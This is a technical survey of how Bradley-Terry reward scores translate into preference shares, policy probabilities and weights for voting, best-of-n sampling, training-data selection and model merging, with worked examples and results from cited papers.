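| 60% A-C-B, 40% B-C-A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20% A-C-B, 40% A-B-C, 40% C-B-A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
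| 20% A-C-B, 40% B-A-C, 40% C-A-B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

First-choice shares are therefore not identifiable from pairwise comparisons, though comparisons do limit them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that

share who rank i first ≤ smallest value of P(i beats j) over all opponents j

because everyone who ranks i first votes for it in every comparison. Here the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The three populations sit at the corners of the region that these limits allow, and blending them produces every combination in between. The normalised scores lie inside the region, so the comparisons can't even show that they are wrong.

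With two responses, the limits add up to one and the shares are exact. With three or more, normalised scores equal first-choice shares if people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

### Training a policy to match the scores

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, nevertheless make normalised scores the target of training. They consider prompts that have no single correct answer, such as a request to suggest a drink. If 51% of people prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, a policy that only maximises reward always suggests coffee. They want the policy to also reflect the minority's preference, so they define a preference-matching policy as one that produces each response with probability equal to its normalised score. In the running example, with strengths 6, 3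 and 1, it would produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Standard RLHF misses this target even with a perfect reward model, because the KL penalty brings in the reference policy's own habits. For any two responses, the best policy's odds are

(odds under the reference policy) × (ratio of the strengths)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 1. Multiplying these probabilities by the strengths gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, so the trained policy produces the responses with probabilities 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. It produces A and B in a ratio of only 4 to 3, although people prefer A to B by 2 to 1. With β = 1, the policy matches the normalised scores only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability, which no real language model does.

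The distortion can be extreme. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to a prompt, the reference policy usually gave one of them almost all the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. Xiao and colleagues call the resulting loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance doesn't help, because the reference probabilities still multiply the result.

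Their remedy is to drop the reference policy and maximise

average of r(x, y) - ln π(y|x)

The average of -ln π is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. In the running example, the objective compares three policies as follows:

| Policy | A, B, C | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best response | 1, 0, 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
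| Standard RLHF | 0.46, 0.35, 0.19 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 2.25 |
| Normalised scores | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

No policy can do better than the last one because, by the same argument as for standard RLHF, the objective equals the logarithm of the total strength (ln 10, or about 2.30) minus the KL divergence between the policy and the normalised scores.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a converse. If the added term depends only on the prompt and the response's probability, it produces the matching policy only if it has the form

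-ln π(y|x) + C_1(x) + C_2(x)/π(y|x)

The extra terms do not change the best policy. C_1(x) adds the same amount to every response, like the free offset in the scores. The average of C_2(x)/π is the same for every policy that can produce all the responses.

### From the formula to a language model

In practice, the plain method often made the output of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, unreadable. The model's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable its text is under its own probabilities, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

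The softmax covers every possible string of tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. If a million nonsense strings each had a strength of 0.01, their strengths would add up to 10,000. A, B and C, with a total strength of 10, would share about 0.1% of the probability. Training a reward model on readable responses doesn't ensure that it scores nonsense low enough to prevent this.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version. A response gets the entropy term if its probability under the reference policy is at least a threshold α, and the usual KL term otherwise. The best policy then matches the ratios of the normalised scores among responses that meet the threshold, but it still multiplies the strengths of the others by their reference probabilities. With a threshold of 0.25 in the running example, B and C keep strengths of 3 and 1, while A's falls from 6 to 1.2 because its reference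 probability is 0.2. The policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.23, 0.58 and 0.19, so a good response that the reference policy rarely produces can still lose most of its share.

They measured success by sampling two responses to a prompt and comparing the policy's relative probability of writing the first response with the reward model's probability that people prefer it. The average KL divergence between them fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with the conditional method on Llama-2-7B (about 29%), and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (about 41%), but the policies remained far from the target. A policy would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always wrote one response of a pair and the reward model gave that response a 21% chance of being preferred. For 2.23, the chance would be 11%.

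### Does matching the scores match people?

The divergence compares the policy with the reward model, so it can't show whether either matches people's preferences. In the 60/40 population, a policy with zero divergence would produce C a third of the time. Xiao and colleagues assume that one set of scores describes everyone's preferences, and perfect training can't fix that assumption if it is wrong.

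The method also needs scores on the right scale. If overfitting had doubled every reward gap, the target in the running example would be 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Xiao and colleagues' theory requires β = 1, but they also divided the rewards by 0.5 and by 0.1, arguing that the result could be closer to the true reward. Dividing by 0.1 turns A's lead over B from 2 to 1 into 1,024 to 1. A developer could instead choose the divisor by temperature scaling on human votes, which would at least tie it to observed preferences between pairs.

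Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show why people disagree. A model that matches it preserves a minority view if some people consistently prefer B to A, but reproduces mistakes if everyone prefers A and sometimes picks B in error. Xiao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calling for matching only on questions of opinion, but people also make careless choices on those questions.

The method also has the near-duplicate problem, because it gives each string of text its own share, and it may therefore favour long answers. On Llama-2-7B, the conditional method with the lowest divergence at β = 1 raised the average response length from 108 to 254 tokens, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. A developer who wants opinions to appear in proportion to the number of people who hold them would have to measure the total probability of each opinion rather than of individual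 texts.

Xiao and colleagues extend the method to models that replace the exponential with another increasing function g, so that i beats j with probability g(r_i)/(g(r_i) + g(r_j)). This relaxes the assumption about how rewards become strengths, but the models still give each response one strength for the whole population and assume IIA, so they can't represent the 60/40 population either.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with three of the same authors, says that nobody yet knows how to define preference matching when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also examines Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any other policy and doesn't need a single score for each response. In the running example, the trained policy would always produce A, because A beats each of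 the other two responses more than half the time.

Shi and colleagues asked whether changing the payoff for each comparison could make the game end at the normalised scores instead. They proved that no smooth payoff can do this in general if it depends only on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, which is all we can learn from a Bradley-Terry comparison. They found other payoffs that work, but these require knowing either the target probabilities or the number of possible responses.

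### A policy with a guaranteed minimum

Kim and colleagues accept that comparisons can't reveal the shares and look for a policy that treats every group tolerably well. They give each response a probability proportional to the upper limit on its first-choice share. In the 60/40 example, the limits of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 become probabilities of 0.43 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.29 for C.

C still gets 29% although nobody ranks it first, but the policy guarantees each response a probability of at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits, which is 1.4 here. Every group therefore gets at least 71% of its share, whichever possible population is the real one. Using the normalised scores as the policy would give B's supporters only 62% of theirs.

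The guarantee gets weaker when the comparisons are consistent with a wider range of group shares. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population, where M is the number of responses. With 20 responses, that limit is 10% of a group's share.

The test of the policy used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Maximising Bradley-Terry rewards without a penalty produced a policy that people preferred to a random choice of film 78% of the time, but some groups got nothing. People preferred the proportional policy to a random choice only 60% of the time, but the worst-served group got an average of 49% of its share.

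The results for language models were less clear. On questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with 0% under direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On a general set of prompts with simulated groups who wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. With groups who wanted different styles, it got 50%, compared with 38%. Kim and colleagues think that errors in GPT-4.1's classification of the responses partly obscured the effect on the general prompts.

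### Estimating the groups' shares

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models has weights that represent shares from the start. It gives each group h its own strengths and a weight w_h, and predicts

P(i beats j) = Σ w_h × p_i(h) / (p_i(h) + p_j(h))

Two groups with weights 0.6 and 0.4 can describe the 60/40 population almost exactly. If the strengths of A, C and B are 10,000, 100 and 1 in the first group and 1, 100 and 10,000 in the second, the predicted probabilities that A beats C, C beats B and A beats B are all within 0.2 percentage points of 60%.

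In the earlier mixture example, 70% of judgments came from a group with strengths 6, 3 and 1 and 30% from a group with strengths 1, 3 and 6. If IIA holds within each group, averaging the groups' normalised scores with weights 0.7 and 0.3 gives first-choice probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons would give 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22. This estimate is too high for B, the middle response for both groups, as it was for C in the 60/40 example.

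When the weights are the shares of two groups, comparisons provide at least as many equations as unknowns only if there are five or more items. With n items, the unknowns are n - 1 strength ratios in each group and one share, or 2n - 1 in total, and comparisons provide n(n - 1)/2 probabilities. Three items give three probabilities for five unknowns, four items give six for seven, and five items give ten for nine.

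Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because these equations aren't linear. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled what had been an open question by proving that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable if there are at least five items. "Generically" means for all values of the strengths and shares except a set of measure zero, so values drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. One exception is when both groups have the same strengths, because any split between them then predicts the same results. The data also never determine which group to call the first.

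In their proof, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the mixture as a system of polynomial equations. They used algebraic geometry to show that if the system has only one solution for one suitable choice of values, not counting swaps of the groups, then it has only one for almost every choice. They checked such a case with computer algebra software.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that first-choice shares aren't identifiable, because it assumes exactly two groups and Bradley-Terry errors within each. Without these restrictions, many different populations fit the same data. The theorem also takes the win probabilities as known and doesn't address how to estimate the mixture from a limited number of votes. Typical reward-model data, with one vote on a pair and few responses per prompt, are far too sparse to give exact probabilities for all ten pairs among five responses. Fang and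 colleagues describe these mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

The estimated weights are also shares of the comparisons, which may differ from shares of people. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives an example with two parties that should count equally, one of which supplies twice as many comparisons. Pooling the data gives that party two thirds of the weight and changes which option wins. In the 60/40 population, if each person in the smaller group labelled twice as many pairs as each person in the larger one, the smaller group would supply 57% of the labels and B would appear to be the majority's favourite. Developers can correct for this only if they know which labels came from which people or groups.

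Recording who made each choice also shows which preferences go together. Suppose each person compares A with C and C with B. In the original 60/40 population, 60% of people choose A over C and C over B. In the population with first-choice shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, only 20% do, although each comparison taken separately gives the same result in both populations. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the distribution of voter types under mild structural conditions. They also report that asking people to choose the best of three responses can identify nearly everything under suitable assumptions.

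### Ensembles that match the votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use weights without trying to identify real groups. They train several reward functions and give each a weight α_k, with the weights summing to one. Each function votes for whichever response it scores higher, and the ensemble's predicted share for response i is the total weight of the functions that vote for it:

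predicted share for i over j = Σ α_k × [1 if r_k(i) > r_k(j), otherwise 0]

The ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, this share equals the fraction of annotators who prefer i. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two is at most ε. Only the order of each function's scores matters, so neither the free offset C(x) nor the scale affects the result.

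In the 60/40 example, two functions are perfectly calibrated if one ranks the responses A, C, B and has weight 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has weight 0.4. A developer could train a policy on each function and choose between the policies at random with these weights. Users would then get A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never.

But the other populations in the earlier table provide equally well-calibrated ensembles. One of these ensembles would produce A only 20% of the time, and B and C 40% each. Halpern and colleagues aim for any ensemble that matches the pairwise fractions, and note that pairwise data can't determine how often people would rank a given response first in a larger set.

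Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough, however many annotators there are. In a simple version of the argument, we sample k annotators at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. If a fraction p of all annotators prefers the first response, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 - p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference of at most 10 percentage points. At least one sample must do as well as the average, so a suitable ensemble exists.

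Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is much harder. Even with a single prompt, a finite list of m responses and the exact fraction for every pair, no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless P = NP, although one with at most on the order of m² functions always exists. The difficulty comes from deciding which sets of fractions a population could produce. For example, no population of people with consistent rankings could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 90% of the time each. Each person can hold at most two of these three preferences, so the fractions can't add up to more than 2. With many responses, there are too many such restrictions to check efficiently, and a polynomial-time algorithm that always found the ensemble could also be used to solve other problems known to be hard.

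A calibrated ensemble might still include a function that encodes extreme views almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers and keep the error bounded, but the guarantee is loose. If ε is 0.0001 and developers want to keep the bound on the error after removal near 0.012, a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators at a rate above 12 percentage points plus eleven times the lowest achievable rate.

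Because the problem is hard to solve exactly, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train each new model on the difference between the annotators' votes and the current ensemble's predictions, then adjust all the weights. This requires the actual vote fractions, but many datasets keep only the majority's choice, which would make the 60/40 population look as if it unanimously ranked the responses A, C, B.

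They trained ensembles of eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets with several annotations per pair. Three datasets used human annotators, and the fourth used scores from other models. They compared the results with the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve if it had to assign a 100% share to one response in each pair. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response, that error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Ensembles of only two to four models had lower error than this limit on new prompts, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

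The limit is a weak standard for judging Bradley-Terry models because they can predict a split vote. A reward gap of 0.41 predicts 60%, and in the 60/40 example the single fitted model has an average squared error of only about 0.001. Beating the limit therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts vote fractions better than an ordinary reward model with calibrated probabilities. The ensemble's advantage is that each of its functions has its own highest-scoring response, so a developer can build policies that represent different views.

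To check that the functions in an ensemble differed, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings differed substantially, though less for the smallest dataset, which covered only summaries. But this test can't show that any of the functions represents an actual group of people.

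## Do scores work as weights for votes, samples and merged models?

Scores can work well as weights, but the right conversion depends on what the weights are for. Some weights have to equal a probability or a share. If 60% of annotators belong to one group, a mixture model that gives that group a weight of 0.5 is wrong. Other weights only have to produce good decisions. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out that multiplying every voter's weight by the same factor never changes the winner of a vote, so weights of 6, 3 and 1 pick the same answer as weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Voting weights therefore don't need to sum to one, and should be judged by how often the vote is right.

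### Votes among sampled answers

Developers often have a language model solve a problem several times and let the solutions vote on the final answer. Suppose two samples answer X, with reward scores of 1.0 each, and one answers Y, with a score of 2.5:

| Voting rule | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per sample | 2 | 1 | X |
| Sum of the scores | 2.0 | 2.5 | Y |
| Sum of the scores, after adding 1 to each | 4.0 | 3.5 | X |
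| Softmax weights, temperature 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | Y |
| Softmax weights, temperature 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | X |

Adding 1 to every score adds two points to X's total and one to Y's. Training does not determine the constant C(x), so this arbitrary offset can change the winner when a vote sums raw scores. The offset does not affect softmax weights, but the result then depends on the temperature, and X wins at any temperature above 1.5/ln 2, or about 2.2.

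At temperature 1, and assuming IIA, Y's total of 0.69 is the probability that a judge who sees all three solutions picks the one that answers Y, not the probability that Y is correct. Repetition also matters differently here than it did for near-duplicates, because two samples that reach X independently are evidence for X, though an exact copy of one of them adds no further evidence.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) converts each prompt's scores to z-scores before softmax voting. A very high temperature then gives a majority vote, and a very low one gives best-of-n, which takes the answer of the highest-scoring sample. Because z-scores discard the scale, scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 2.5 become -0.71, -0.71 and 1.41, and so do scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. The third sample therefore gets the same weight whether its score implies an 82% preference over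 each of the others or a preference barely above 50%.

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, apply min-max scaling to each answer's average reward and to its frequency, then average the two. With only two answers, this produces a tie whenever one is more frequent and the other has the higher average reward, however large the differences are. X and Y would both get 0.5. Another of their rules would pick X. It accepts any answer that at least half the samples give, and otherwise takes the answer of the highest-scoring sample.

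### Log-odds weights

When the voters' accuracies are known, there is an exact formula for the best weights. Suppose that two answers are equally likely beforehand, that voters make independent errors, and that voter i is right with probability p_i. If X is correct, the probability of the recorded votes is the product of p_i for everyone who voted for X and 1 - p_i for everyone who voted for Y. If Y is correct, p_i and 1 - p_i change places. Dividing the first product by the second and taking the logarithm gives

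log-odds that X is correct = Σ over X's voters of ln(p_i/(1 - p_i)) - Σ over Y's voters of ln(p_i/(1 - p_i))

Each voter's weight should therefore be ln(p_i/(1 - p_i)), the log-odds that the voter is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

Suppose two voters with 60% accuracy choose X and one with 75% accuracy chooses Y. Their log-odds weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 1.10, so Y wins, and its probability of being correct is σ(1.10 - 0.81), or 57%. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would elect X by 1.20 to 0.75. Halving all three log-odds would still elect Y, but the sigmoid would then give a probability of 54% instead of the correct 57%.

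Multiplying all the weights in a vote by the same positive number never changes the winner, but adding the same number to all of them can. Adding 1 to each of these weights, for example, would make X win. Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the scale of the scores but not their offset, so raw reward scores lack the meaningful zero that vote weights require. For log-odds weights, zero means that a voter is right half the time, and a voter who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

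The formula requires the voters' true accuracies, which developers rarely know. A voter who got all ten test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, and could outvote everyone else. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* shows that the weighted vote is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when estimates replace the true accuracies. A simple majority vote requires no estimates, but according to *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026), it is generally optimal only if the voters are equally reliable, the errors are symmetric, the options are equally likely beforehand and all mistakes are equally serious.

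### Learning vote weights from labelled solutions

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, extend this argument to solutions scored by a process reward model. They assume that the samples are independent once the correct answer is given, and that all wrong answers are equally likely. The best weight for a solution is then

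ln( P(score | correct) / P(score | incorrect) ) + ln( q(m - 1) / (1 - q) )

where q is the language model's chance of solving this problem and m is the number of different candidate answers. By Bayes' rule, this weight equals the log-odds that the solution is correct, given its score, plus ln(m - 1). With two candidate answers, ln(m - 1) is zero, and the formula is the log-odds weight again, with the solution's calibrated probability in place of the voter's accuracy.

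With more candidates, wrong solutions are spread across more answers, so agreement is stronger evidence. If there are five candidate answers, the second term is still positive, at 0.98, for a model that solves a problem 40% of the time. But if a solution's score is four times as common among incorrect solutions as among correct ones, the first term is -1.39 and the total is -0.41, so the solution counts against its own answer. Neither a majority vote nor a vote that sums scores between 0 and 1 can use this evidence.

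To estimate the weights, Kuang and colleagues collect solutions to a calibration set of problems, together with their scores and whether each was correct. They tried three methods:

- Estimate both score distributions with smooth curves, and estimate q for each new problem from the calibrated scores of its solutions.
- Use the weight logit(score) - logit(b), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 - p)), and choose the b that gives the most correct votes on the calibration set.
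- Use the simpler weight score - b, and choose b in the same way.

The constant b sets the zero point that the scores lack, so a solution that scores below b has a negative weight. The last two methods choose b based on the decisions it leads to, so the resulting weights need not equal anyone's log-odds.

The main test covered 35 combinations of five language models and seven process reward models. These are the average accuracies for three of the process reward models on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 samples per problem:

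| Process reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-n | Sum of raw scores | Logit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The gain over summing raw scores was negligible for the first reward model and about three points for the others. Averaged over all 35 combinations, voting with logit weights beat raw-score voting while using about 37% as much computation on MATH and 21% as much on the smaller MATH500. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, with only 50 calibration questions each, logit weights gave 58.8% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for raw scores and 54.6% for a majority vote.

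The method closest to the theory did worse than the two simple ones in most cases. It needs an estimate of q for each problem, and the average error in that estimate was above 0.2 for most reward models. The best weighting function also varied widely from problem to problem. When Kuang and colleagues used the correct answers to fit weights to each problem separately, accuracy with the Llama-based reward model rose to 65.3%, but a model they trained to predict such weights didn't generalise.

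### Choosing a sample at random

Best-of-n always selects the highest-scoring response, which is often one that the reward model overrates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes the choice random instead. The policy generates n responses, and the method picks response i with probability

exp(r_i / temperature) / Σ exp(r_j / temperature)

where the sum covers the n responses. A temperature near zero gives best-of-n, and a very high one picks a response uniformly at random.

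As the number of samples n grows, the method's output distribution converges to the best policy under the RLHF objective, with the temperature in place of the KL coefficient β. In the running example, suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With a temperature of 1 and two samples, the method returns them with probabilities 0.15, 0.38 and 0.47. With unlimited samples, the probabilities become 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29, the same as for RLHF with β = 1, whereas best-of-n would always return A.

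The paper proves that the KL divergence between the limit and the method's output is at most ln(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of exp(r/temperature) under the reference policy, divided by the square of its mean. In the running example, V is 0.56 at temperature 1 and 2.25 at temperature 0.5, so the lower temperature requires about four times as many samples for the same guarantee. The selection probabilities don't have to match the frequency of any event, because they are only a rule for choosing.

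*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a simulation with up to 80 samples, a suitable temperature reduced the harm from picking overestimated responses. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this on simulated robots. A fixed policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each and gives it a score:

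0.5 × safety + 0.5 × progress on the task

The selection works the same way here, although these aren't Bradley-Terry scores. Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the predictions, such as an arm that responds too strongly to commands, and counted how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety constraint.

Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with accurate predictions, but only to 47.0% with faulty ones. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion in one group of tasks near a human hand fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this group after seeing the results, but the decline also appeared with more repetitions.

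With the over-responsive arm, soft best-of-n at the better of the tested temperatures moderately raised safe completion over all 60 tasks, from 47.8% to 52.2%. No single temperature was best for every type of error.

Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights on safety and progress. They took saved decisions from three tasks, rescored every candidate with an accurate simulator, and looked for the weights whose softmax selection would have earned the highest true reward. In the group of tasks near a human hand, 80% of episodes were completed safely using these weights with 30 candidates, and 86% with 75. At 75 candidates, the refitted weights gave 43 safe completions in 50 episodes, compared with 34 for soft best-of-n with the original weights.

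Refitting didn't work everywhere. Over all 57 tasks not used for fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% with the over-responsive arm. With an under-responsive arm, refitting lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8%. For noisy object positions, the fitted safety weight was zero, and both safe completions and violations increased.

The fitted weights for the over-responsive arm were 5.8 for safety and 12.1 for progress. Dividing them by their sum would give 0.32 and 0.68 and leave the best-of-n choice unchanged, but it would make a softmax choice about 18 times softer. The refit also softened selection. With all scaling factors included, the original softmax multiplied each score by about 350, while the refitted one multiplied safety by 93 and progress by 193. The improvement could therefore come from softer selection as well as from the new balance, and Khattar and colleagues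 say they tested the procedure as a whole.

### Selecting training documents

The same exponential weights can select text for training a language model. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5-turbo compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities, such as educational value. They trained a small Bradley-Terry model on the results and used it to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens. They then drew documents without replacement, each time with probability proportional to

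exp(rating / temperature)

until they had 30 billion tokens. An efficient way to do this is to divide each rating by the temperature, add independent Gumbel noise, and keep the documents with the highest totals. The selection thus follows the Plackett-Luce model, with random noise playing the part of a judge's errors.

When we draw several documents without replacement, their chances of selection differ from their weights. If we draw two of A, B and C with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their chances of being selected are 0.92, 0.78 and 0.29. Wettig and colleagues also rescaled the ratings to a variance of one, so a temperature of 2 is measured in standard deviations instead of Bradley-Terry log-odds. At that temperature, a document rated two standard deviations above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked in any one draw, whether the judge would prefer it 60% or 99% of the time.

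They trained a new language model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. For educational value, the results were:

| Selection | Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | Average accuracy on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9% |
| Highest-rated documents only | 10.59 | 46.7% |
| Weighted draw, temperature 2 | 8.91 | 46.7% |
| Random, with 50% more data | 8.46 | 46.8% |

Taking only the highest-rated documents gave the same average accuracy as the weighted draw, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. It also always made at least one of the ten tasks worse, while the weighted draw improved all ten. The most useful weights therefore favored high ratings less strongly than taking only the top documents does, because the model also needed variety.

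A successor, *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026), replaces the exponential weights with percentile thresholds. It trained Bradley-Terry raters on finer educational qualities and kept only documents above the median for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, which left 16% of 322 million documents. Percentile thresholds use only the order of the ratings, so the offset and scale don't affect which documents are kept.

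Models trained on mixtures with the filtered documents averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for the standard educational corpus. An accidental variant with a stricter threshold for teaching structure reached 39.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Garrod and colleagues didn't test weighted draws, so the results don't show whether they work better than thresholds.

### Merging models

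A merged model is a single model whose parameters are a weighted average of other models' parameters. Bradley-Terry strengths measure how often each model's outputs win, and they don't predict how a model with averaged parameters will behave. A developer could still normalise the strengths and use them as weights. If the outputs of three models had strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

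*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives merging weights from a user's preferences. It starts with a library of expert models, each trained to maximise one reward, such as factual accuracy or brevity. The user compares pairs of outputs, and the method uses these choices to estimate how much the user cares about each reward. The weights are therefore parameters of the user's preferences, not normalised scores of the experts or their outputs.

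For each pair, the method calculates the reward contrast, a list of the differences d_k between the two outputs' standardised rewards, and scales the list so that its largest entry has size 1. The user prefers the first output with probability

σ( Σ w_k d_k / T )

where w_k is the weight on reward k and T is the temperature of the user's choices. Scaling each contrast discards its size, so a slight advantage in accuracy counts as much as a large one if nothing else differs.

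The choices depend only on the ratios w_k/T, so doubling all the weights and T would leave the choices unchanged. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes this ambiguity. If a user's choices give ratios of 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, their sum is 4, so T must be 1/4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A less consistent user with the same priorities might have ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, which give the same weights but a T of 1/2. Normalised item scores, by contrast, change with the temperature, because softmax exponentiates before it divides by the sum.

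Separating the weights from the temperature also requires enough variety in the comparisons. Shen and colleagues show that the choices determine all the ratios if the contrasts span the whole space of rewards, so that no direction in that space is perpendicular to every contrast. Suppose the more accurate output is always briefer by the same standardised amount, so that every contrast is (1, 1) or its reverse. Ratios of 3 and 1 then predict the same choices as ratios of 1 and 3. If the more accurate output is instead always longer by that amount, every contrast is (1, -1) or its reverse. Ratios of 3 and 1 then predict the same choices as 5 and 3, so the weights could be 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.625 and 0.375. In both cases, more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't determine the weights.

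One of the libraries has 29 rewards, so its weights can vary in 28 independent directions. Ten comparisons provide direct information about at most ten of them. For the rest, the method relies on a prior that treats all rewards alike. It merges the experts using the posterior mean of the weights, so with no comparisons it weights them equally.

Even if we knew the user's weights exactly, merging the experts with those weights might not give the best model. Shen and colleagues state as a separate assumption that merging this way maximises the user's total weighted reward. This would hold if each reward fell in proportion to the squared distance from its own expert's parameters, at the same rate for all rewards. If each reward instead changed linearly with the merging weights, one expert alone would always do at least as well as any mixture. We can't tell from the comparisons which case is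 closer to the truth.

The experiments covered radiology summaries, image captions and short stories. Language models played users with different tastes, both to supply the comparisons and to judge the results. The figures show how often they preferred the personalised merge to each alternative after 100 comparisons, leaving out ties and inconsistent judgments:

| Alternative | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
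|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of all experts | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Merge that allows negative weights | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| Separate DPO training for each user | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

The weights carried information about the users. Shen and colleagues tested six pairs of simulated users, and in every pair each user preferred the model built from their own choices. The researchers also ran a small test with human judgments, but its only annotator was one of them.

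The method's weights were more stable than the maximum-likelihood weights across different sets of up to 100 comparisons, but the simulated users preferred the maximum-likelihood merges on all three tasks. The merges with negative weights did better still, although they also combined the experts' parameters in a slightly different way. Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one makes them easy to read as a user's priorities, but it may rule out some of the best merges.
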